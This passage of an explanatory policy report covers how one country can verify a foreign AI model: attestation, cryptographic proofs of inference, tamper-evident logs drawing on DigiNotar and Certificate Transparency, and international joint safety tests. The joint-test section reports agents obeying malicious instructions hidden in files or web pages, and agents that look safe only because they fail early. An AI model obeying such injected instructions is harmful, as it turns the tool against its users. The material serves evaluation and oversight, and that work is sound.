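One partial remedy is to run the same test on hardware from several manufacturers. As Schnabl and colleagues point out, each party can then rely on the attestation it trusts most, and a forger would have to defeat every manufacturer's hardware to fool everyone. However, this makes it harder to keep the weights secret, because the developer must load them into every environment, and a single broken one would leak them. A US developer might accept this risk with two American manufacturers, but would be much less willing if one were Chinese.

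### Proof without trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof lets C trust mathematics and its own software instead of a chip maker. The developer first commits to the weights. Its software cuts them into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the hashes in groups until a single short value remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final value is its root. Once the developer has published the root, it can't swap the weights unnoticed, because changing any of them would change the root.

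Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to be proved as y = F(W, x, r), meaning that the model's function F produces the answer y from the committed weights W, the prompt x and a random seed r. The seed determines the random part of the model's word choice, and the developer must not be able to pick it. Software breaks F down into a very long list of simple equations, often called a circuit, in which each step must follow from earlier ones. For a model with 32 billion weights and a text of 16,384 tokens, the full record of these steps has about 600 billion entries.

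C's regulator cannot go through 600 billion entries, so the proof relies on random checks. The software encodes the equations as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if a check uses a random point out of q possibilities, a false claim passes with a probability of at most d/q. Sable draws these points from roughly 2¹²⁴ possibilities. Solberg adds up all the ways a cheat might get through and puts the chance of success at about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, or one in 10³¹, including a credit for the computing work each attempt requires. The developer's software derives the random points by hashing the earlier parts of the proof, so the regulator does not have to send them. This stops the developer from picking convenient points and lets anyone check the finished proof years later.

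A zero-knowledge proof adds random masking so that the checker learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Sable doesn't use this masking. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

Proofs also require exact arithmetic, which AI models normally don't use. Models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. Usually this changes only the last digits, but sometimes it changes a word in the output, and every word after it can then differ. A provable model must therefore use whole numbers with fixed rounding rules.

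The whole-number version is a slightly different model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. These are small losses for most users, but the laboratory in A would have to test the whole-number version, since a safety result for the original would not cover it.

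### How the cost has fallen

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens, according to Solberg's comparison. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the same system at 388 seconds on a 7-billion-weight model. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports a 2025 figure of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight model on a single processor core.

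The best systems of late 2026 are much faster. Sable proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving takes 50 times as long as running the model. Adjusted for model size and text length, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because it ran on a newer GPU. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which hides the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. On one H100, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Infobae's *Anthropic creó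 un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's paper, reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model. Proving with FlashProve still takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time that a common program needs to process the same text.

Not every system has improved as much. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested a general-purpose tool on versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found that proving took 104 to 526 seconds on CPUs for a context of 16 tokens. The fast results come from software written for particular GPUs and types of model.

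FlashProve has several limits that would matter to C's regulator:

- It accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than many real conversations. Sable reaches 16,384.
- By default a proof covers one token. An optional mode covers a whole reply at about the same speed, but it applies a looser test than whether each token was the model's first choice.
- It does not check random sampling, which most chatbots use. Solberg adds that a reply which the provider cut short would still pass, as a shorter reply.
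- Ordinary replies do not fit. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that of 192 replies from the model in its usual arithmetic, none matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token.
- One commitment to the weights serves about 16 million requests. The developer must then make a new one, and someone has to confirm that it covers the same model.

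The software that checks the proofs also needs to be checked. Anthropic and its partners used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, to prove that the protocol accepts only true claims and hides the weights. They also wrote a slow checker in Lean as a reference. The fast checker that people would normally use has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. C can compile both checkers from public code and compare them itself, but it can't do the same with a processor.

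| | Largest model tested | Cost compared with an ordinary run | What C must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits (protected hardware) | 8 billion weights, compressed | About 48 times the GPU price; perhaps 5 times on protected GPUs | The hardware maker, the machine's physical security and the published code |
| Sable (proof, weights not hidden) | 32 billion weights | 41 to 50 times the time | Hash functions and the checking software |
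| FlashProve (proof, weights hidden) | 400 billion weights, 17 billion used per token | 70 to 95 times the GPU time | Hash functions and the checking software |

Proving every answer in a large commercial service costs too much, but C may not need every answer proved. At FlashProve's speed, proving a safety test of 1,000 questions would take one GPU about two and a half hours if each question and its answer together filled the 1,024-token window. This would be cheap for a company that sells a frontier model. Tests in which the model works on a task for hours do not fit in the window.

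C could also check a sample of everyday answers. Suppose the developer secretly uses an untested model for a share f of its answers, and the regulator demands proofs for n answers picked at random after customers have received them. The developer escapes detection with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 1%, 300 proofs give about a 95% chance of catching at least one answer from the untested model. At Sable's price, they would cost around $20 for an open model. The developer must not be able to guess which answers the regulator will pick. It must also serve all customers the whole-number version, because otherwise even honest answers would fail the check.

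Attestation has an advantage over cryptographic proofs in tests that use secret questions, because the auditor can send encrypted questions into a protected environment that the developer can't see into. With a cryptographic proof, the developer runs the model and sees every question. If the developer has already committed to the weights, it can't adjust the model to those questions, but the auditor can't safely reuse them for the next model. A regulator might use protected hardware for the test and for daily service, and keep cryptographic proofs for checking samples and resolving disputes.

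Some methods need less computation but provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals only those along one path through the model. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the check about 12. But one path covers a tiny part of the calculation, so the method may miss small changes, and it reveals the weights along that path. Another system, TOPLOC, compares statistical fingerprints of the calculation. Its checker needs a copy of the model, which C doesn't have if the weights are secret.

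### A proof of identity is not a proof of safety

Both methods prove that the model that serves customers is the same one a laboratory tested. Even a sound test's result holds only under the conditions of the test, and a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights.

Most commercial services put hidden instructions before each user's question and filter the answers. Many also let the model search the web, run programs or send messages. But the hash of the weights stays the same when a company removes a filter or connects the model to laboratory equipment. Forough and colleagues stress that a protected environment around one component does not automatically cover the rest of the system, and that external tools and storage often remain outside. C's rule would have to specify that the measurement includes the weights, the program that runs them, the standing instructions, the filters and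 the tools the model may use. The longer this list is, the more often an ordinary update will change a hash and require a new approval.

Some of these changes are harmless. A company may correct a spelling mistake in its instructions or fix a security hole in its software within hours. Requiring a new safety test for every change would discourage such repairs. The regulator could approve certain kinds of change in advance, but somebody would have to judge whether each change qualified, because a hash cannot show what kind of change was made.

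Neither method covers undeclared machines. This gap is less serious for C's narrow question because customers' software can require an attestation or a proof with each answer, and an undeclared machine could not supply a valid one.

### Evidence that must last for years

A regulator needs to check a signature when it admits a model today, but a court may need to check the same signature in 2035, after an accident or during a dispute over who knew what. By then, the cryptography behind it may no longer be secure.

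Most digital signatures today rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Whoever owned one could calculate a private key from the public one and sign anything, including a backdated test report. Standards bodies have therefore introduced post-quantum signatures, which rely on problems that experts expect quantum computers will be unable to solve. The main American standard, ML-DSA, uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

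Signature methods can also weaken without a quantum computer. Many systems once used RSA, an older method, with 1024-bit keys, which experts now consider too short. Researchers have studied lattice methods for less time and could still find better attacks on them. In 2024 the American standards agency, NIST, proposed to disallow the older signature methods after 2035, so a court in 2035 may well be examining a signature whose method is about to be disallowed.

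The main danger for evidence about AI is uncertainty about dates. If C's regulator checked a report in 2026 and kept a record of the check, a later break in the signature scheme would not invalidate it. A court that first sees the report in 2035 has a harder task, because a forger who had obtained the key could have produced the report the week before. The regulator can fix the date while the signature is still sound by entering the report's hash in a public log or having someone sign the whole package again with a newer method. Hashes are less of a worry, since known quantum attacks weaken good hash functions only moderately.

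A laboratory can switch to a new signature method within weeks, but a key built into a chip is hard to change, and a data centre may run the same processors for years. If the signature method used by those chips failed, new attestations from the machines would immediately become worthless, even though the machines still worked. Schnabl and colleagues use conventional cryptography in their prototype but suggest that a real system might use post-quantum methods instead. Countries that want to rely on attestation should ask for post-quantum methods before the developer buys its chips.

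If encryption is broken later, the loss of secrecy can't be undone. An eavesdropper could record a developer's encrypted weights on their way to a protected environment and decrypt them once the encryption fails. The weights may have little commercial value by then, but if the model was dangerous enough to need testing for biological weapons capabilities, the developer and its government would still not want strangers to have it.

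The newest proof systems are better protected against quantum computers than some of their predecessors. zkLLM and *NanoZK* (2026) rely on mathematics that a quantum computer could break, which would let a cheat forge proofs. Sable and FlashProve build their commitments from hash functions instead, but this makes the proofs larger. A NanoZK proof for one component of a model takes under 4 kilobytes, while a FlashProve proof takes about 19 megabytes. An authority keeping a million FlashProve proofs for ten years would need around 19 terabytes of storage, which is affordable. Signatures can also be based only on hashes. A laboratory could sign an important report twice, once with ML-DSA and once with a hash-based method, so that a forger would have to break both.

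## What can audit logs establish?

An attestation or a cryptographic proof covers one moment or one answer. C's regulator will also want to know what happened over many months, such as which version of the model served customers in March or when the developer changed a filter. The usual evidence is a log, a running record of events. But the developer would keep this log, and could edit it if it were an ordinary file. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect whether anyone has altered or deleted an entry.

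### From hash chains to Merkle trees

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the developer edits the entry for 3 March, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Correcting the stored hash changes the next entry's own hash, so the developer would have to rewrite every later entry too. The developer could still do this, so someone outside must keep a copy of the latest hash.

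Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm an entry in the middle of a log of one billion entries, the regulator would have to follow the chain to its end. That takes 500 million hashes of 32 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes in total.

A Merkle tree, the structure that developers use to commit to a model's weights, needs far less data. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which specifies public logs of website certificates, work through an example with seven entries:

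```
             root
           /      \
         k          l
       /   \      /   \
      g     h    i     j
     / \   / \  / \    |
    a   b c   d e   f  |
    |   | |   | |   |  |
    1   2 3   4 5   6  7
```

The letters a to f and j are hashes of single entries, and every other letter is the hash of the two hashes below it. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and publishes both.

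An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 4, the operator sends the regulator c, g and l. The regulator hashes entry 4 to get d, combines c and d to get h, combines g and h to get k, and combines k and l. If the result matches the signed root, entry 4 is in the log. Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Thirty levels can hold 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, so an inclusion proof in a log of one billion entries needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

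A consistency proof shows that the new log extends the old one, with every earlier entry unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the regulator saved the root, k, when the log had four entries. The operator then only has to send l, because k and l together give the new root. If the regulator had saved the root at three entries, the proof would be c, d, g and l. The regulator could rebuild the old root from g and c, and the new root from all four hashes. For a billion entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes.

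Both proofs depend on everyone having the same root. A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one to the regulator in C and the other to the regulator in A. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their specification leaves the remedy to others. The two regulators could compare their roots for the same number of entries. If the roots differed, the operator's signatures on them would prove the fraud to anyone. Even rival governments could exchange a 32-byte root each day, but they would have to keep doing it.

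### DigiNotar

Website certificates are the fullest working example of cross-border governance by protocol. When a browser opens a bank's website, it must verify that the public key it receives belongs to the bank. An organisation called a certificate authority checks who controls the site and signs a certificate that links the site's name to its key. The browser accepts the certificate if the browser's maker has put that authority on a built-in list. A Dutch authority can therefore vouch for an American website to a user in Iran without a treaty between the three countries.

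*Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of certificate authorities on a browser's list at about 600. Any of them could issue a certificate for any website, so every site was only as safe as the weakest authority.

In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the investigation carried out for the Dutch government. The intruder reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the breach. But it had missed a certificate for Google's websites, which attackers used in August to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. According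 to Mozilla's *Protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011), a user of Google's Chrome browser encountered the attack.

Investigators of the DigiNotar break-in identified 531 false certificates but could not tell whether there were more, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled and someone had tampered with the logs. They therefore could not take the absence of a suspicious entry as a sign that nothing had happened. ENISA concluded that the only remedy was to remove DigiNotar from every browser. An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year against a European standard, yet the investigators found weak administrator passwords and no antivirus protection.

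Nightingale (2011), Mozilla's director of Firefox engineering, announced that the removal of DigiNotar from the browser's trusted authorities was complete and permanent. The Register's *Dutch CA banished for life from Chrome, Firefox* (2011) reported that Chrome did the same. The Dutch government used DigiNotar certificates for some of its services and asked Mozilla to exempt them. Mozilla at first agreed, according to a copy of its announcement on Launchpad, a site for software developers, but the government withdrew its assurance about the certificates after auditing the company. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* judged that the loss of trust had effectively ended DigiNotar's certificate business.

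### Certificate Transparency and Symantec

Google engineers published the first version of Certificate Transparency in 2013. Authorities that issue website certificates submit them to public logs run by other organisations. The log returns a signed timestamp, and browsers can refuse any certificate that comes without one. Website owners watch the logs for certificates in their own names. Laurie and colleagues stress that the logs let people detect false certificates but don't prevent them. If a log's operator issues a timestamp and then leaves the certificate out of the log, the timestamp is evidence against the operator.

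Under this system, browsers would have rejected the false certificate from DigiNotar's intruder unless the intruder had logged it where Google could see it. Chrome required logging for all certificates issued after April 2018, and Apple followed later that year.

The logs also helped expose failures at Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. In 2015 Google used them to discover that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec described these certificates as tests. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper certificates in the logs. The Chrome team's investigation grew from 127 certificates to at least 30,000, and the team concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise companies that issued certificates on its behalf. Symantec called Google's account exaggerated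 and put the number of faulty certificates at 127.

Chrome withdrew its trust in Symantec in stages, ending in October 2018, and other browser makers also dropped the company. By then Symantec had sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. After the DigiNotar attack, ENISA had worried that the largest authorities might be too big to remove. Browser makers avoided this problem by giving websites more than a year to replace their certificates.

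A few browser makers were able to impose the removal without an order from a court or regulator because nearly everyone reaches the web through their software. The logs gave them good evidence, but someone who didn't control a browser could have done much less with it.

### The EU's answer to the browser makers

In 2014, the EU's electronic identification law, eIDAS, created "qualified" website certificates, which state who is legally behind a site. Niestadt (2023), in *Qualified certificates for website authentication*, explains that the European Commission wanted more websites to use the certificates, so it proposed requiring browsers to recognise and display them. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) objected that browsers' own requirements for certificate authorities were in some respects stricter than the draft law. Dikshit (2025), in *EU Policies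 Meet Global Practices*, describes how security researchers and browser makers warned of harm in open letters, while others dismissed their arguments as disinformation.

Article 45 of the European Union's revised regulation, adopted in 2024, requires browser makers to recognise qualified certificates and show users the identity information in them. Article 45a lets a browser maker act against particular certificates only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It must then notify the Commission and the national supervisor in writing. The supervisor investigates and, if the certificate keeps its qualified status, asks the browser maker to end its measures.

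If an issuer of qualified certificates failed as DigiNotar did, browser makers could still block its certificates first, but a European supervisor would then review the decision. However, the regulation's recital 65 leaves browser makers free to choose how to secure connections and check domain names. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025), which sets the technical standards from 6 January 2027, also allows issuers to bind a qualified certificate to another certificate. A browser could then secure the connection with an ordinary certificate under its own rules and use the qualified one to show the owner's name. Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, asked the European Commission to state that issuers of qualified certificates need not join the browser makers' own approval programmes.

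Cloud companies that agreed to host only proven models would have a similar power over AI developers. If most of these companies were American, governments elsewhere would have the same reason to limit the companies' discretion.

### Logging duties for AI

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. They would apply to the model in the running example only if it formed part of a high-risk system.

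Article 12 doesn't require the log to be tamper-evident or require anyone outside the company to hold a copy. A provider could therefore comply with a log that it can edit, as the intruder at DigiNotar could edit that company's logs. Six months is also a short time to keep logs if a court may need them as evidence years later.

The revised eIDAS regulation offers a stronger option, although it was not written for AI. It defines a qualified electronic ledger, which must be run by a supervised provider and make any later change immediately detectable. Courts throughout the EU must presume that records in such a ledger are intact and in the right order, but not that they are true. An AI company could enter hashes of its Article 12 logs every hour, and anyone who disputed their integrity would have to overcome the presumption. But the presumption would not bind courts outside the EU.

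### A common format for signed statements

In June 2026 the IETF published SCITT, a general design for logging statements about products. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, treats Certificate Transparency as a special case of SCITT. The paper's examples come from software, but the design would also work for an AI model.

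The laboratory in A would send its signed test report to a transparency service, which operates a log. The service checks the signature and whether the report meets its admission rules, adds the report to the log, and returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof. C's regulator can check the receipt later without contacting the service. The service must also log its admission rules, so that auditors can see which rules applied when it accepted the report.

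Several features of SCITT suit countries that do not fully trust each other. The laboratory can register the same report with services in A and C and attach both receipts, and C's regulator needs to check only the one from the service it trusts. If the laboratory later finds a mistake, it can register a correction under the same model name, but it can't erase the original report. Another laboratory can register a conflicting report, but SCITT has no procedure for deciding which laboratory is right, so C's regulator must decide for itself.

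The laboratory can also register only a hash and keep the report private. This is useful for AI logs, many of which contain users' conversations that a company cannot publish and may have to delete. If the log holds only a hash of each conversation combined with a random value, the company can delete the conversation and the random value without invalidating the log. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the pattern of entries can still reveal information, such as the order in which a company built and signed its products.

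### Records of what agents claim and who authorised them

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, produce far more events than any regulator could read. In *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) proposes that agents attach a checkable record to each important claim. The proposal extends two common protocols, one that connects agents to tools and one that lets agents exchange messages.

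Suppose an agent working for a lender in A refuses a loan to someone in C because a payroll record shows a low income. Under Kadaboina's scheme, the agent would log the income figure, the location of the payroll record, a hash of that record, the time, and a signature. An auditor in C could fetch the payroll record, check that its hash still matches the one in the log, and compare the income figures. This check always gives the same result for the same inputs, so an auditor in either country would reach the same answer. But the auditor needs access to the payroll record, and A's privacy law may not allow that.

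The scheme also covers claims based on a direct quotation, a logical inference or a comparison with an earlier case. Inferences and comparisons are harder to check if another language model has to judge them, because commercial models don't reliably give identical outputs to identical inputs. An auditor can repeat the model's judgment to see whether it changes, which is useful but isn't proof. Kadaboina used a program to check 38,563 possible states of the protocol and found no violation of its rules. This is good evidence that the design is consistent, but it doesn't test how well the scheme works in a real bank. Kadaboina also acknowledges that an adversary could invent the source document, and that a valid record doesn't establish that the lender's decision was lawful.

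*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different gap. Current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, for example because it held a valid password or key, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the authority to let it act. If an agent from A orders chemicals from a supplier in C, the supplier can learn little from a valid key about whom to sue.

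Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that ties each agent to at least one legal person. Machine-readable legal terms would govern what the agent may do, and software would check those terms each time the agent acts. The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority, and the supplier could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues list the registry's legislation and practical testing among the open questions. C's courts would also have to accept an entry in A's registry as proof of responsibility, and no record format can settle that legal question.

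### False and missing entries

A tamper-evident log proves that nobody has altered an entry since it was added, but not that the entry is true. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. A bribed laboratory could therefore obtain a valid receipt for a false test report.

Missing entries are harder to deal with than false ones. The developer could commission five tests, fail four and register only the pass. Birkholz and colleagues recommend refusing any statement that lacks a receipt from a trusted service, which would stop the developer from relying on an unregistered report. This rule would not expose the four failures, because the developer does not want to show them to anyone.

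An audit log can reveal missing entries because the operator signs the total number. An auditor who receives 9,000 entries from a log of 10,000 knows that 1,000 are missing. A signed count would have helped the outside investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, who worked without all the relevant files. However, it cannot reveal events that were never logged.

Regulators could require laboratories to register each test before it starts, as many medical journals require for clinical trials. A test with no published result would then be visible. The developer could still test the model privately first and commission the official test only when it expected to pass. That would matter less if the official test was sound, because the model would still have to pass it.

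For everyday use, the best evidence that a log is complete comes from people who know independently what it should contain. Google knew which certificates it had requested, so it could recognise the ones it hadn't. AI customers could make a similar check if each answer came with a receipt and their software confirmed that the answer was in the log. As with sampled proofs, checking a random sample can expose even rare omissions, and 3,000 answers from customers would give about a 95% chance of exposing a developer that left one answer in 1,000 out of the log. The customers must keep the answers themselves, because a sample from the developer's own files could omit the same answers as the log.

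Other evidence can come from equipment and records outside the developer's control. Hardware can sign entries as events happen, bills and electricity meters can show activity that the log leaves out, and inspectors can try to account for all the chips. Each source provides only some of the missing evidence. For example, an electricity meter might show that a data centre was busy all night, but not which model it was running.

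Customers can't notice missing log entries for a model that a company uses only internally, because they never see its answers. The people most likely to notice a missing entry are the company's own employees, so the regulator would depend on inspections and on legal protection for employees who report what they know.

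## Would a common evaluation give the same answer in every country?

The regulator in country C can learn from a signed and logged report which model a laboratory in country A tested and what score it reported, but not whether a laboratory in C would have reported the same score. If competent laboratories report different scores for the same model, the developer can pass in A and fail in C even though nobody has cheated. Government institutes have been running the same tests on the same models since 2024, and their scores have sometimes differed enough to change a verdict.

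### What a test must specify

"Ask the model 500 biology questions and count the dangerous answers" is too vague for two laboratories to carry out in the same way. They need an evaluation protocol. Nine countries and the EU run a network of testing institutes, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) defines a protocol as the full set of procedures in an evaluation, from choosing the questions to scoring the answers. For the agreed test in C's law, the protocol would have to fix at least:

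- the model version, and also the company that serves it, because some providers run compressed copies or accept less text, which can change what the model can do
- the tasks, with a version number, and a rule that the laboratory tries out its prompts on different questions from those it reports
- the languages, and how far translators may adapt names, places and laws
- the tools, such as web search or the ability to run programs, and how much text the model may produce before the test stops
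- the attempts, meaning how many tries the model gets at each task, whether one success in ten counts as a success, and how much randomness the laboratory allows in the answers (a setting called temperature)
- the scoring, including who or what marks the answers, since evaluators often use another language model as the judge
- the level of access, for example whether the laboratory tests the public product or a copy without safeguards

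According to the network's guidance, laboratories should always score answers in the same way but shouldn't always use the same prompts. A prompt that works well for one model may hide what another can do. Evaluators have to experiment to find out what a model can do, a process they call capability elicitation, and some laboratories will put more effort into it than others. A laboratory that makes little effort may miss some of a model's abilities, which helps the developer because a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is a pass.

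### The joint tests since 2024

The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. China is not a member. The work is partly political even among these members, as the American institute, CAISI (2026), promised to keep advocating for US interests in the network's discussions.

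Members have published three joint exercises, and Singapore and South Korea followed with a comparison of their own in June 2026.

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Tasks and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics and reading comprehension; a knowledge test in 14 languages, which only the US ran |
| Early 2025 | All members except the US, led by Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, in 10 languages |
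| July 2025 | The same nine members | Two unnamed models as office agents, two others as hackers | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in each of 9 languages; 119 hacking tasks |
| June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three unnamed models | 12 office and customer-service tasks |

In the first exercise, all three institutes gave the model the same mathematics test, with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore at first scored the model at 89.9% and the United States at 96.4%. Staff then shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and cut off long answers at different points. After they aligned these details, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

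Scores on the reading test ranged from 73.3 in the UK to 82.7 in the US. The institutes had chosen to write their own prompts, and the US institute had spent more time on its prompts, so there was no mistake to correct. If a law had set the threshold at 80, the result would have depended on which institute wrote the prompts.

For the second exercise, the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and compared an AI judge with human reviewers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that the judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on less than 5% in some other languages. The judge often failed to flag answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair must be in and advised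 seeing a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the details would help someone test the hair.

Some prompts also did not test the same thing in every country. Canadian reviewers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to tempt the model into infringing that copyright no longer tested anything there. Laboratories in different countries can share a test of biological knowledge, but a test of whether a model helps people break the law needs a different answer key wherever the law differs.

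The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots, and agreement got worse. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks and the other in about 23%. Two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The human reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Each score came from a single run, and with 156 tasks per language, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

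The Farsi results suggest that a good safety score can reflect poor ability. When the testers hid malicious instructions in a file or web page, the agents obeyed them less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that reviewed the Farsi answers concluded that this was because the agents were worse at following Farsi instructions and using the translated tools. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it.

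In the hacking tests, the UK, the EU and Australia let two models try each task ten times. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model had mixed results on 45, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the second had mixed results on 39. A laboratory that allowed one attempt would therefore report very different abilities from one that allowed ten. Raising the sampling temperature lowered one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text the models could produce made almost no difference, although Seah and colleagues note that this may not hold for stronger models.

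Singapore and South Korea then ran the experiment most relevant to C. They agreed on the tasks, models, scoring criteria and AI judge, but each built its own software to run the test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) compares the results for three models on two sets of tasks, giving six pairs of scores. In five pairs, the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe differed by less than five percentage points. In the sixth, the model was fully correct and fully safe in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's version and 21 of 60 in Korea's.

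A gap that wide would arise by chance in about one in a hundred comparisons, and the chance of finding at least one among six pairs is somewhat over one in twenty. The software probably made a difference, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The two institutes disagreed mainly about how well this model did its job. They agreed almost completely on safety, with one finding it fully safe in all 60 runs and the other in 59 of 60.

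Safety scores for agents can be misleading because an agent that fails early can look safe. In one run, an agent had to summarise software problem reports without revealing the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The AI judge credited it with protecting the data, while the human reviewer said that the test had never reached the risky step. Baek and colleagues mark such cases as "not applicable" and count them separately. These cases made up 19% of the safety criteria for one model on one set of tasks in the Korean runs. A protocol that left them out of the report would make the least capable agents look safer than the evidence supports.

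### What chance does to a legal threshold

Two laboratories that follow a perfect protocol exactly will still get slightly different scores, because each tests the model on a limited number of tasks. Suppose C's law bars any model that gives dangerous help on more than 12% of tasks. The developer's model has a true rate of 10%, which is the rate a laboratory would find if it could test unlimited tasks of this kind. Each laboratory draws 500 tasks.

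The usual measure of chance variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of tasks. With a true rate of 10% and 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.34 percentage points. A laboratory's score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or about 2.6 points, 95% of the time, so an honest laboratory could easily report anything from 7.4% to 12.6%.

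When two laboratories test independently, both scores vary, so the margin of error for the difference between them is √2 times the margin for a single score, or about 3.7 percentage points. The laboratory in A could report 8.6% and the one in C 12.2% without either having made a mistake, and the model would be legal in A but illegal in C.

A model with a true rate of 10% will score above 12% about 6% of the time, so the two laboratories will disagree on whether it passes roughly one time in nine. Wrongly passing a model is more worrying. A model with a true rate of 14%, which the law is meant to keep out, will pass about 11% of the time. If its developer can commission five independent tests and show C only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 44%. This is a strong reason to make laboratories register each test before it starts.

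C's legislature could put the burden of doubt on the developer by requiring the whole margin of error to lie below 12%. To pass a 500-task test, the model could then give dangerous help on at most 47 tasks (9.4%). Few dangerous models would pass, but the model with a true rate of 10%, which complies with the law, would pass only a little over a third of the time. A law that sets a threshold without specifying the number of tasks and how to treat doubtful cases leaves much of the decision to whoever runs the test.

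Adding tasks narrows the margin slowly. A laboratory would need about 3,500 tasks to cut it from 2.6 points to 1, and experts have to write and check questions about biological weapons by hand. Allowing a third verdict for models that score near the threshold would take less work. Those models would face further tasks until the result was clear, while models that score well below or well above the threshold would get an answer at once.

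These figures assume that each laboratory draws its own tasks. If A and C used the same 500 tasks and the model always answered each task the same way, their scores would match exactly. But those tasks might happen to suit the model, and then both scores would be too high by the same amount.

### Why a repeatable result can still be wrong

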